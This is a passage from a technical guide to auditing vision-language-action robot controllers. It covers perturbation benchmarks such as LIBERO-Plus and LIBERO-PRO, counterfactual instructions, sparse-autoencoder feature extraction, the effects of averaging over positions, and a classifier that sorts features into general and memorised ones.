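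The same reasoning applies to the background and the wording. With two settings each for object, place, scene and wording, every task needs 16 combinations. Changing one factor at a time would take only five, including the original, but it would miss joint effects, which are common. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of several changes and each pair of them. Pairs hurt performance more than would be expected if the changes acted independently. A controller that copes with a moved can or a moved camera alone may still fail when both have moved.

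Some changes alter what the instruction means. For example, moving one of LIBERO-Spatial's two identical bowls can make it unclear which bowl the instruction refers to. *AxisGuide* (2026) solves this by removing the second bowl before moving the first.

The auditor also has to hold some tasks out of her search for features. She should set aside whole tasks, since other episodes of a task she has already used look almost the same. In LIBERO even that is not enough. If she holds out one of the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, the other nine still contain its scene. She needs three kinds of held-out test, and the different kinds of feature should behave differently in them:

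| Held-out test | Feature tied to a scene | Task-level feature | Policy-level feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task, familiar scene | Same effect | No effect | Same effect |
| Familiar task, new scene | No effect | Same effect | Same effect |
| New task, new scene | No effect | No effect | Same effect |

The last row matters because a feature that needs *either* a familiar scene *or* a familiar instruction would pass the first two tests. All three tests need tasks in which the relevant event occurs.

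A task can be new to the auditor's search or new to the controller. Tasks that are new to the controller give stronger evidence about what an owner might ask for, but the robot may be unable to do them. Zhou and colleagues describe a controller that could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in one instruction. If the success rate is zero with and without the feature, it cannot reveal an effect, so the auditor has to measure where the arm went.

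### Moving, swapping and removing objects

These changes show which cues the robot's behaviour depends on, even before anyone looks inside the network. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and π0.5 with 50 episodes per task, varying the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording, the task and the surroundings. When positions changed, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero, and π0.5 did best on LIBERO-Goal, with a success rate of 0.38. In a test that moved objects by increasing amounts, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved more than about 0.2 units, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. The paper gives no physical scale for those units, so these distances are hard to compare with the five centimetres that Grant and colleagues moved the basket.

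In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, the robot has to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the arm closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stands. Confusing one object with another could explain the first result but not the second, which a stored location could explain. They present both results as illustrations and don't report how often each happened.

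*LIBERO-Plus* is a larger benchmark, with 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO tasks that cover seven kinds of change. Several papers from 2026 test controllers on it. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) tests MCF-Proto, which expresses movements relative to a local frame that depends on what the robot sees, rather than to fixed directions in the room. *ΔWAM* (2026) tests a world-action model, a type of controller that also learns to predict how the scene will change. The table compares these controllers' success rates, in per cent, with those that Fei and colleagues measured for older controllers.

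| Controller | Camera moved | Arm's starting pose changed | Instruction reworded | Layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 28.5 |
| π0 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 58.8 | 68.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (one version for all tasks) | 55.6 | 21.7 | 81.0 | 68.7 |
| The same, after more training on varied scenes | 92.8 | 30.3 | 85.8 | 77.6 |
| MCF-Proto | 69.7 | 66.0 | 80.1 | 82.1 |
| ΔWAM | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 58.4 |

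π0 scores 68.9% here with a changed layout but zero in *LIBERO-PRO* with changed positions, partly because the layout score combines two kinds of change. When Fei and colleagues separated them, adding unfamiliar objects to the table made little difference to π0 and four other controllers, while moving the target object lowered success a lot. They also kept the target's relations to its neighbours intact, so their shifts may have been milder than those in *LIBERO-PRO*. An auditor who wants to separate the effect of an object from that of its position should therefore ignore the combined score and look only at episodes in which the target moved.

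A controller can also score well under new backgrounds without having learned to ignore them, because new wallpaper hardly changes what the camera on the robot's wrist sees close to an object. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera and left the wrist camera working, three controllers still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of episodes. With both cameras black, success fell almost to zero.

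The fourth row of the table gives results after training on more than 20,000 episodes from altered scenes. This training greatly improved results with a moved camera, but the altered scenes no longer test whether that version transfers from ordinary LIBERO. *StarVLA-α* (2026) follows the stricter procedure of training the controller only on the standard demonstrations and using the altered scenes only for testing. Extra training also changes the network, so a feature that an auditor found in the old version may do something else in the new one.

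### What has changed in newer controllers

The best controllers on *LIBERO-Plus* no longer typically show the near-total collapses seen in 2025. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports overall scores of 84.6% for π0.5 and 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the controller ABot-M0 scores 96.75% on ordinary LIBERO and, without further training, 80.03% across all the altered versions.

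But the averages hide large weaknesses, which differ from one controller to the next. ABot-M0 does worst when the arm starts in an unusual pose (60.77%). ΔWAM does very well there and worst when the layout changes. The controller that *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* introduces falls to 9.8% when the camera moves. An auditor therefore has to test her own controller rather than rely on a list of another's weak points. Ranking the causes of failure from these figures would be a mistake, because a "changed pose" may be a bigger change than a "changed light". *RoboSeed* makes this point about its own results.

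*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures each controller against its own score in unaltered scenes, under the same test software. That is a sensible minimum, but a success rate still leaves out how the robot succeeded. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, also tracked the objects themselves. They measured progress as

$$d_0 - d_T,$$

the target's distance from its goal at the start minus the distance at the end, and added up how far the other objects travelled. On ordinary LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of episodes and a controller called VLA-JEPA in 97.1%. Yet in π0.5's episodes the other objects travelled an average of 0.687 units, against 0.036 for VLA-JEPA. Records of this kind can show whether an arm went to the wrong object, went to an empty place or never got going, all of which count equally as failures in a success rate.

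### Changing only the instruction

A counterfactual prompt changes the instruction but keeps the scene the same. Grant and colleagues tried several kinds, including an empty instruction, a negated one and one that names the wrong object. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on LIBERO-Object and from 92.6% to 5.8% on LIBERO-Goal. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate dropped only slightly on LIBERO-Object but fell to 12% on LIBERO-Goal.

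The LIBERO-Goal results are close to what guessing would produce. The ten tasks share one layout, so a robot that always performed the same task would score 10%. X-VLA, another controller in the study, scored 10%, and GR00T N1.5 scored zero. On LIBERO-Object, X-VLA scored 60% and GR00T N1.5 scored 70%. The general pattern therefore holds for four controllers, which need the instruction far more when the scene does not indicate the task.

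Fei and colleagues also gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction. Like Grant and colleagues, they found little change on LIBERO-Object, but they saw a significant drop only on LIBERO-Long. Grant and colleagues' result is easier to believe because the layout of LIBERO-Goal does not reveal the task. The two teams may have used different versions of the controller, and neither paper resolves the disagreement.

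The π0.5 figures also cover only ten starting arrangements of objects. Each figure is based on 500 episodes, made up of 50 repeats of each of ten tasks, and every repeat of a task began from the same arrangement. The repeats make the rates precise for those ten arrangements but provide little evidence about others.

Another weakness of an empty instruction is that the robot has probably never been given one. A drop in success could mean that the controller needed the information, or that the unfamiliar input disrupted it. With an empty instruction, SmolVLA, a small controller, failed all 500 LIBERO-Object episodes, although the other four controllers did better on LIBERO-Object than on LIBERO-Goal. SmolVLA also failed 12 out of 12 attempts with a one-token instruction or with irrelevant text, which looks more like disruption than a lack of information.

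Replacing one ordinary instruction with another avoids this. Fei and colleagues took a scene in which the robot normally picks up alphabet soup and asked for the tomato sauce in the same scene instead. Success at the new task dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original one. Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, and it did the task in 96.7% of runs (29 of 30), compared with 86.7% (26 of 30) under the normal instruction. The difference is too small to give any reason to think that the negation encouraged the robot, but the negation plainly did not stop it. This is worrying if an owner expects the robot to obey "don't", but unsurprising, because LIBERO's demonstrations always show a robot performing the task.

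The instruction may also matter at only one stage of an episode. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, split successful runs of OpenVLA-OFT into phases at the points where the arm's motion changed. They replaced the camera images, the arm's position readings or the instruction in some phases, and reran each episode from the start so that every change could affect what the robot saw next. To score each input in a phase, they restored the inputs one by one in 128 random orders and averaged the success that each added. The most influential input changed from phase to phase in 25 of 30 tasks. Blanking the instruction for a whole episode averages over these phases, so an auditor could miss a moment when success depends on the instruction. Here too, each task had a single starting arrangement.

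### From a failure to its cause

These tests measure the behaviour of the whole policy. In the scenes tested, several controllers rely on an object's usual place more than on the object itself, and on the instruction mainly when the scene is ambiguous. The tests don't identify the feature responsible, because different faults inside the network would produce the same behaviour. When an arm reaches for the place where the basket used to be, the network may not have represented the basket's new position. It may have represented the new position, like the maze agent that tracked the cheese, without later layers using that information. Or the backbone may have selected the right target and the action expert may still have produced the old movement.

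When a policy fails after a camera shift, it is easy to blame the wrong part. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) realigns the image vectors with those from the original viewpoint, and the policy then works without other changes. A researcher who had seen only the failure might have concluded that the controller had memorised its movements. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* suggests another source of brittleness, the format of the output. A controller that describes movements in fixed room directions needs different numbers for the same intention whenever the geometry changes, so it can fail without having stored any particular episode.

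Probes do not settle the question either. The probes that Grant and colleagues trained on the controllers' late layers identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy, so π0.5 may well have a feature that represents the word "not" but does not affect what the arm does.

Grant and colleagues go further and argue that steering a single feature cannot separate an object from its position, because the two vary together in every feature the network learned. That seems right for familiar scenes but too pessimistic when the object has moved, as it did in their later experiment with a real arm. The auditor should therefore save the network's activations during all of these runs, including the failed ones. If a feature tracks the basket's new position while the arm still goes to the old one, that feature is probably not what sends the arm there.

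## Extracting the features to be tested

The auditor now has recorded activations from many tasks and scenes. She has to choose a method for dividing them into features, because the recordings don't show where one feature ends and another begins. Depending on the method, the same part of a network can look like one feature that drives the whole policy or like ten features that each serve a single task.

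### How a sparse autoencoder works

Both Swann and colleagues and Grant and colleagues use a version of the sparse autoencoder called TopK. Let $h$ be an activation with $d$ numbers, and let the dictionary contain $m$ features, each with a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of length one. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ from the activation and computes a score for every feature. The TopK step keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction and adds up the results:

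$$u = W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b), \qquad z = \mathrm{TopK}_k(u), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the offset to minimize the reconstruction error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ over many recorded activations. It uses no labels for grasps or baskets. But if every grasp pushes the activation the same way, a single direction for grasping is an efficient way to reduce the error.

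Suppose a layer's activation has three numbers and the dictionary has four features, with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0). Let $b$ be zero and $k$ be 2, and let each score be the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction. For the activation (3, 0.2, 1), the scores are 3, 0.2, 1 and −1.64. TopK keeps the first and third scores, so the decoder returns (3, 0, 1), with a squared error of 0.04.

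In this example the second feature had a small positive score, but its recorded strength is zero. A feature can therefore have a strength of zero even when its event is present, because $k$ other features scored higher. If a hand enters a cluttered kitchen, features that respond to the clutter may push a hand feature out of the top $k$, and the hand feature would seem to work only on tidy tables. The auditor should save the scores $u$ as well as the final strengths $z$.

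Some features may never reach the top $k$, and ordinary training can't improve these dead features. Both teams add a second term to the training objective, with a weight of 1/32, that trains up to 512 of them to reconstruct what the active features leave out.

### Dictionary size and training data

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses a third method to find features that can warn of a failure. The method penalizes the total strength of the active features instead of fixing $k$, so their number can vary from one activation to the next.

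| Study | What the autoencoder encodes | Size of dictionary relative to the layer | Features active at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swann and colleagues | One average over all positions per timestep | Equal for π0.5, half for OpenVLA | 100 in π0.5's backbone, 64 in its action expert |
| Grant and colleagues | Each position separately, with averages for comparison | 4 or 8 times as large | 64 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Each position separately | Several times as large | Varies |

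Swann and colleagues use a dictionary of 2,048 features for π0.5's backbone, as many as the layer has dimensions. In their tests, larger dictionaries left many more features dead and were no easier to interpret. They think a small dictionary is enough because robot datasets are much smaller than those used for language models. However, if the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, as superposition implies, a dictionary of this size has to leave some out or merge them.

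The size of the dictionary can change a feature's apparent scope. If the network represents grasping a lid and grasping a mug separately, a small dictionary may combine them into one "grasp" feature that seems to work across tasks. A large dictionary can instead split a single grasping computation into separate features for lids, mugs and cans, each of which looks task-level. An auditor should therefore repeat her analysis with at least two dictionary sizes and distrust any verdict that changes between them.

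The value of $k$, the number of active features, also matters. Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial with one layer of its action expert replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction. The robot succeeded in 8 of 30 episodes with 32 active features and 28 of 30 with 128, compared with 24 of 30 without the replacement. The reconstruction with 32 features evidently left out something the robot needed.

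A dictionary can also fail outside the data used to train it. For the controller X-VLA, an autoencoder trained on LIBERO explained 99% of the variation in the first layer's activations on LIBERO, but only 34% on tasks with a different robot arm. In the middle layers, reconstruction on the new arm was no better than always guessing the average activation. A feature that seems to disappear in a new setting may therefore still be in the network, in a form that the old dictionary can't represent. The auditor needs to check the reconstruction error on the held-out tasks before she calls a feature task-level.

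### What averaging can hide

At each timestep, π0.5's backbone processes hundreds of image positions and about 20 text positions. Swann and colleagues average them all into one vector. They argue that the timestep is the natural unit of robot data, since it pairs one observation with one action, and that single image patches mean little on their own. They also averaged to save storage, since keeping every position in one layer for their 2,000 DROID episodes would have taken about 3.5 terabytes.

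The cost of averaging is easy to calculate. If a feature has strength $s$ at $q$ out of $P$ positions and is absent from the rest, its strength in the average is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{q}{P}\,s.$$

Averaging a feature's strength over the 50 action positions in π0.5's action expert can hide a feature that is strong at only a few of them. If a feature for closing the gripper has strength 10 at two positions and zero at the rest, its average is 0.4. A background feature with strength 1 at all 50 positions averages 1, so it outranks the gripper feature despite being ten times weaker where the gripper feature occurs. The average also loses the order of the actions, so closing the gripper at the start of the chunk gives the same average as closing it at the end.

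Averaging activations across positions could bias the comparison between policy-level and scene features. The look of a table affects hundreds of image patches in every frame, so averaging preserves it well, while a decision that the robot makes in every task may appear at only a few positions and be diluted. A dictionary trained on these averages could make a controller seem more tied to its training scenes than it is.

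Ahmed and colleagues make a similar objection to Swann and colleagues' finding that most features are memorised. They encode each position separately and treat the position as part of the feature's meaning. They also use a larger dictionary because most positions are image patches, which could otherwise take up nearly all the features. The names they gave to features in one set of runs stayed accurate in runs from unseen starting states and in an unseen task. But they also replaced human labelling with a fixed naming rule, so the difference between the two studies can't be attributed to averaging alone.

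Swann and colleagues' own attempt to separate the positions was less encouraging. They kept a vector for each piece of text but still averaged the image patches from each camera, so it wasn't a full test. One of the resulting features responded to nouns in the instruction and never to verbs. But most were harder to interpret than the averaged features, and fewer than ten per layer showed signs of being general. The researchers suspect that this approach needs more data.

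### Running the robot through the autoencoder

Grant and colleagues directly measured the damage from averaging. They replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction at every timestep while the robot attempted LIBERO tasks. The autoencoder either rebuilt each action position separately or rebuilt their average and copied it to every position. The table gives success rates averaged over the layers they tested.

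| Controller | Normal | Each position rebuilt | Average rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (action expert) | 90% | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95% | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 95% | 51% | 80% |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 67% | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 (action generator) | 84% | 80% | 83% |

For π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, the action positions clearly contain different information that the robot needs. The usual training score did not reflect this. In π0.5, the averaged reconstructions made the robot fail even though their error was no more than 5%.

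The results for the other controllers depend on how the reconstruction is written back into the network. With averaging, full replacement makes every position identical. Residual write-back keeps the original activation at each position and adds only the change the autoencoder introduces. In single matched comparisons, switching to residual write-back raised the success rate with averaging from 0% to 73% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2% to 82% in GR00T N1.5 and from 3% to 100% in X-VLA. Grant and colleagues report no such test for π0.5.

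Because residual write-back leaves the differences between positions in place, that improvement shows only that an edit based on the average need not disrupt the robot's movements. It doesn't show that the averaged features contain the missing information. X-VLA's 80% and GR00T N1.5's 83% are also weak evidence that averaging is harmless, because the paper is inconsistent about them. Its section on averaging attributes both figures to full replacement, while its introduction says the two models tolerate averaging only with residual write-back.

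Even within one controller, averaging may preserve one kind of information and destroy another. Grant and colleagues gave X-VLA a meaningless instruction, then added back the difference that the real instruction makes to the activations in its language pathway. The robot completed the intended task in 50 of 90 episodes. When they first passed the activations through an autoencoder that treated each position separately, it succeeded in 54. With an averaged autoencoder and an averaged difference, it succeeded in 2, about the same as with a random change. Averaging the difference without an autoencoder reduced successes to 14, so most of the loss came from the averaging.

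Many of Swann and colleagues' features come from layer 5 of π0.5's backbone. When Grant and colleagues tested the backbone, averaged reconstructions reduced success to zero at every layer from 0 to 12. Swann and colleagues never put their reconstructions back into the robot, so a feature they found at layer 5 can still be real and useful. But their dictionary is incomplete, so failing to find a policy-level feature in it would be weak evidence that the network lacks one.

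Grant and colleagues added a training term that favours similar features at neighbouring timesteps, since a robot's situation rarely changes much from one frame to the next. In all five controllers, success was lower than with ordinary per-position autoencoders. In π0.5, the similarity between neighbouring sets of feature strengths rose from 0.86 to 0.997, which erased distinctions the robot needed between phases of the task.

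A poor result can also come from the controller's output format. With the original OpenVLA, success was zero at every layer except the last, although the autoencoders explained 87% to 96% of the variation in the activations. A small error can put one of OpenVLA's action tokens in the wrong bin, and the errors build up over the seven tokens of a movement. An auditor shouldn't conclude from this failure that the features are wrong.

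*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tries to fix the mismatch between small errors and large effects during training. Let $e = h-\hat h$ be the reconstruction error, and let $g_n$ be the gradient that tells how the log-probability of the robot's actions changes with the activation in example $n$. The paper measures

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(e\cdot g_n)^2,$$

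which is large only if the error points in a direction that affects the actions. Training with this weighting reconstructed the activations less accurately overall but preserved the action probabilities better.

### Probes, neurons and attention heads

If the auditor already knows what she is looking for, she may not need a dictionary. She could label the frames in which a hand is near the arm and train a linear probe,

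$$\hat y = w\cdot h+c,$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted label. The vector $w$ is then her candidate direction. Swann and colleagues consider probes an excellent choice when labels are available, and prefer autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to label. They also tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, but could not interpret its results.

A probe can learn to detect anything that occurs together with its label. If hands appear only in scenes with a red tablecloth, a probe for hands may detect the tablecloth instead. The auditor should train the probe on some tasks and test it on others, as she would with a feature from a dictionary.

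Candidate features can also come from the network's weights. The MLP in each layer adds up fixed vectors, one for each of its neurons, to produce its output. A researcher can compare each vector with the model's vocabulary to see which words it matches most closely. When Grant and colleagues did this for the last layer of π0.5's backbone, they linked 40% of its 16,384 neurons to verbs of motion and 18% to the state of the gripper. In the first layer, the shares were 26% and 6%.

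Because these directions come from the weights, the list of candidates doesn't depend on the tasks the auditor recorded, which is an advantage over an autoencoder trained only on LIBERO. But a neuron associated with the word "pick" may not be active when the robot picks something up. Swann and colleagues also warn that feed-forward directions remain heavily mixed, so one direction may combine several concepts.

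Attention heads are also candidates, but they are routes for information rather than directions, because each head separately determines which positions to copy from and what to copy. An auditor could block the head that carries information from the basket's image patches to the action positions and check whether the arm still finds the basket. The experiment with the apple and the banana tested routes of this kind between the backbone and the action expert. A route can be policy-level even if the information it carries changes with the task, because the robot may use the same route to locate a basket, a bowl and a stove.

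### When a feature needs more than one direction

An ordinary autoencoder gives each feature one direction and one strength. That is enough for a property like "the gripper is closed", but the gripper's position in space requires three numbers. An autoencoder may represent a quantity like this with many separate features, each active in a different part of the workspace.

An auditor can mistake a general feature for a task-specific one when an object's position coincides with the task. If LIBERO always puts the basket on the right, a feature for the right side of the workspace may be active only in basket tasks. The auditor would call it a basket feature, even though the network uses one general representation of position in every task.

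*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* avoids this by replacing each direction with a block of several directions:

$$\hat h=\sum_{g=1}^{G} z_g D_g .$$

Here $z_g$ is a vector with a few entries, and $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$. The method keeps the $k$ blocks whose vectors $z_g$ have the largest norms. The norm measures how strongly the feature is present, and the entries give its value, such as the gripper's position. With one entry per block, the method reduces to a TopK autoencoder.

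For a fair comparison, the experimenters trained the blocks and the ordinary autoencoder features on the same 52 million activations from 45,344 episodes, without averaging across positions. In the controller MolmoAct2, individual blocks predicted the robot's state and progress better than individual features did, and removing a block changed the planned movement more than removing a feature. This is partly because a block contains several numbers. The experimenters also redirected the arm to another object by editing blocks or features at the position of the instruction's noun, leaving the instruction unchanged. This took an average of 2.2 blocks or 3.5 ordinary features, but each block had three numbers, so the block edits changed more numbers in total.

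Blocks therefore seem most useful for quantities that vary continuously, such as position. An auditor with an ordinary dictionary can look for the same problem by checking whether several narrow features activate one after another as an object moves across the table. If they do, she should test them as a group.

### Seeds, untrained networks and raw coordinates

An autoencoder starts training from random numbers, so a feature may be an accident of one run. Swann and colleagues trained seven autoencoders on the same activations from different random seeds. In an example episode, the strongest features reappeared across seeds with similar timing. This suggests that the strongest features are not accidents of one run, but it is little evidence about the other two thousand.

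The auditor also needs to know whether a feature's scope is stable across training seeds. One seed might produce a single "grasp" feature where another produces separate lid and mug features. Repeating the training cannot reveal a coincidence in the data, though, such as a basket that never moves.

Another control is to run the same images through a copy of the controller's network with random weights and train an autoencoder on the resulting activations. Grasps look alike on the wrist camera, so even an untrained network's activations may change in a similar way at each grasp. If this autoencoder also yields features that activate at grasps in many tasks, finding such features in the trained controller cannot by itself show that it learned a general grasping computation. Neither Swann and colleagues nor Grant and colleagues report this control.

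Swann and colleagues made a related comparison with SigLIP, an image encoder trained on ordinary pictures but not on robot data. Its features were active much more of the time and didn't coincide with events such as grasps. They conclude that the features they found in π0.5 emerged during robot training. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, since an image encoder differs from a language-model layer in more than its training data. A closer comparison would use the same layer of the vision-language model before it was trained on any robot data.

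The simplest control is to skip the dictionary and treat each raw number in the activation as a candidate feature. Ahmed and colleagues applied their naming rule to single neurons, raw coordinates and random directions from the same policy. None of these received a name that held up in new episodes, but many of the autoencoder's features did. This is good evidence that their dictionary found structure that raw coordinates don't show. An auditor should run her own test of scope on the same three kinds of candidate, because a test that many random directions pass is too easy.

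### Where language-model methods need care

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* warns that the standard methods rely on properties of language models that VLAs often lack. It lists seven, including a single stream of activations, a single conversion from activations to words, layers that all work alike, one pass through the network per output, and a known correct answer. It finds that between two and six of the seven are missing, depending on the controller's design. The methods still produce plausible numbers in those cases, but the numbers no longer mean the same thing.

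π0.5 lacks most of these. Its backbone and action expert have separate streams of different widths, so each needs its own dictionary, and the auditor can't match a grasping feature in one with a grasping feature in the other by comparing directions. The expert outputs movements, so its neurons can't be read through a vocabulary. Nor is there a single correct movement to compare with, because many paths lead to the same can. That is one reason to measure success by running the robot.

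The expert makes ten passes to turn noise into movements. Swann and colleagues record its activations only in the last pass but change them in all ten. A feature that represents a nearly finished movement at the end may do something else at the start, when the movement is still mostly noise.

Finally, the auditor has to check that the robot uses the activations she records. Grant and colleagues found that SmolVLA's running controller bypasses the usual point for reading and changing a layer, so they had to work inside the layer. Swann and colleagues added random feature directions at the last layer of π0.5's backbone, and the arm's movement did not change, probably because the action expert reads from the backbone before that layer produces its output. Features found there could look clear and consistent in every task without being able to affect the arm's movement.

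## Screening features by when they fire

An auditor with a dictionary of two thousand features can't test each one on a running robot. When Jin and colleagues removed features one at a time, they ran every task five times per feature. Doing the same for 2,044 features across the 40 LIBERO tasks would take 408,800 episodes. But the auditor can use recordings she already has, without running a robot, to check when each feature fires, meaning when its strength rises above zero. She can then shortlist the features that might matter in many tasks.

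### Four statistics from recorded episodes

Swann and colleagues built a screen of this kind. They compute four numbers for each feature from the demonstrations used in fine-tuning:

- Episode coverage, $c$, is the share of all episodes in which the feature fires at least once.
- The mean onset count, $\bar o$, is the number of times the feature switches on per episode, averaged over the episodes in which it fires. It switches on when its strength passes 0.1 and off only when the strength returns to zero, so small fluctuations don't count as new onsets.
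- The mean peak magnitude, $\bar a$, is the feature's highest strength in each of those episodes, again averaged.
- The relative run length, $\bar \ell$, is the average length of an unbroken active stretch, as a fraction of the episode.

Suppose a robot puts two cans in a basket in 200 timesteps. A feature that fires for ten timesteps at each grasp and each placement has four onsets and a relative run length of 0.05. A feature for the colour of the table, active from start to finish, has one onset and a relative run length of 1. Swann and colleagues expect general features to fire in short bursts at recognisable events in many episodes, and memorised features to stay active through most of an episode but in only a few of them.

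This is a reasonable guess about how the two kinds of feature differ, but it's not part of their definitions. A feature for "the gripper is holding something" could be as general as any other and still stay active for half of every episode.

### Working the formula by hand

To combine the four numbers, Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand and fitted a logistic regression. For LIBERO it gives

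$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma\left(-4.20 + 1.89\,\bar o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,\bar a - 0.36\,\bar\ell\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability, and the feature counts as general if that probability is above one half. For example, an invented feature might fire three times per episode in 99% of episodes, with a peak magnitude of 0.5 and a run length of 0.1. Its sum is −4.20 + 5.67 + 1.78 + 0.26 − 0.04 = 3.47, which gives a probability of 0.97. The table applies the formula to this feature and four other invented ones, all with the same magnitude and run length.

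| Invented feature | Onsets | Coverage | P(general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires three times in almost every episode | 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Fires once in every episode | 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Fires once in each pouring episode | 1 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Fires twice in every LIBERO-Object episode and nowhere else | 2 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Fires three times in each of 17 near-identical episodes | 3 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

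The second feature appears in every task, but the classifier still labels it memorised. The formula makes this label hard to avoid, because a feature with one onset per episode, full coverage and a very short run length reaches one half only if its average peak exceeds 0.98. Swann and colleagues scale each activation to length one before encoding it, so that single feature would have to account for nearly the whole activation.

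The pouring feature might work in any kitchen and with any jug, but it scores only 0.12 because pouring is rare in the data. Any feature confined to one LIBERO task would score low for the same reason, since each task supplies only about 2.5% of the episodes.

The last two rows show the opposite error. The ten LIBERO-Object tasks share a scene, so a feature that depends on the look of that scene can reach 27% coverage, ten times that of a single-task feature. If it also switches on twice per episode, the classifier labels it general. The classifier also labels the final feature general, although it responds only to a handful of memorised episodes, because its repeated onsets outweigh its tiny coverage. One extra onset adds 1.89 to the sum, slightly more than raising coverage from no episodes to all of them.

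### How many features the classifier labels memorised

Swann and colleagues applied the classifier to every feature that was ever active:

| Controller and recordings | Layer | Active features | General | Memorised | Memorised, all tested layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | Backbone layer 5 | 2,044 | 32 | 98.43% | 97.37% |
| π0.5, DROID | Backbone layer 5 | 2,046 | 104 | 94.92% | 89.19% |
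| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | Layer 8 | 1,775 | 8 | 99.55% | 99.55% |

For π0.5, the last column covers four layers of the backbone and leaves out the action expert.

One of the 32 general features in the first row, F1129, fires when the gripper grasps an object and again when it puts the object down, so it has two onsets in tasks with one object and four in tasks with two. Its coverage is above 99%, and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.91. Another feature, F445, has the same coverage but gets only 0.58. It fires as the arm nears the final goal, which happens once regardless of how many objects the robot moves. The scores probably differ more because of how often the two events occur in an episode than because of how widely the network uses the features.

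F1129's coverage also casts doubt on its name. In some LIBERO tasks, such as turning on a stove, the robot doesn't put anything down. The stove task alone should supply about 40 of the 1,693 episodes, but a feature with more than 99% coverage can be absent from at most 16. F1129 must therefore fire in many episodes with no placement. It may represent contact more broadly, or it may fire weakly at other moments, since coverage counts any strength above zero.

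Coverage can also hide differences in how strongly a feature fires across episodes. F322, the chess feature from DROID, fires more strongly in one office than elsewhere. Swann and colleagues treat a steep drop in strength after the top episode as a sign of memorisation, but none of the four statistics measures that drop. A feature that peaks at 0.9 in one episode and 0.1 in nine others has the same mean peak, 0.18, and the same coverage as a feature that peaks at 0.18 in all ten. An auditor should plot a feature's peaks from highest to lowest before relying on their mean.

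Features classed as memorised can still be interpretable. Swann and colleagues inspected 120 randomly chosen features from six dictionaries and could interpret 95, far more than the classifier would call general. Many features evidently represent something a person can recognise, such as a particular drawer in a particular scene.

The three rows of the table are hard to compare with one another. DROID has its own formula, fitted to 30 other labels:

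$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma\left(-1.78 + 0.74\,\bar o + 2.36\,c + 0.35\,\bar a - 1.04\,\bar\ell\right).$$

A feature that fires once in half of all episodes, with the same magnitude and run length as before, gets 0.23 from the LIBERO formula, which would label it memorised, and 0.55 from the DROID formula, which would label it general. The difference is partly justified, because DROID's episodes come from many more places, so firing in half of them is stronger evidence that a feature is general. But part of the gap between 98.43% and 94.92% may come from the change of formula.

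The OpenVLA row also uses the formula fitted to π0.5, and its recordings come from ten tasks in a single scene, where a feature that responds only to the scene would have full coverage. The paper describes the controller as fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, yet says that the LIBERO-Goal recordings match its fine-tuning data. Swann and colleagues advise comparing the shares across models and datasets rather than relying on their absolute size, but these problems make even that comparison weak evidence.

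### What thirty labels can support

The classifier was right for all 30 LIBERO features and 29 of the 30 DROID features in leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits it to 29 labelled features and tests it on the remaining one.

This is weak support because the labels and the statistics are not independent. The labellers first looked for candidate general features by their short bursts and candidate memorised features by their sustained activity, then checked which episodes activated each feature most. For the final label they also consulted the feature's onset count, typical activation and coverage, and they dropped any feature that seemed ambiguous. The classifier uses most of the same quantities, so its perfect score mainly shows that a formula can reproduce a rule the labellers had already applied to the clear cases.

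All the LIBERO labels also came from one layer. Swann and colleagues apply the formula to other layers without rescaling the inputs, although typical peak magnitudes may differ between layers.

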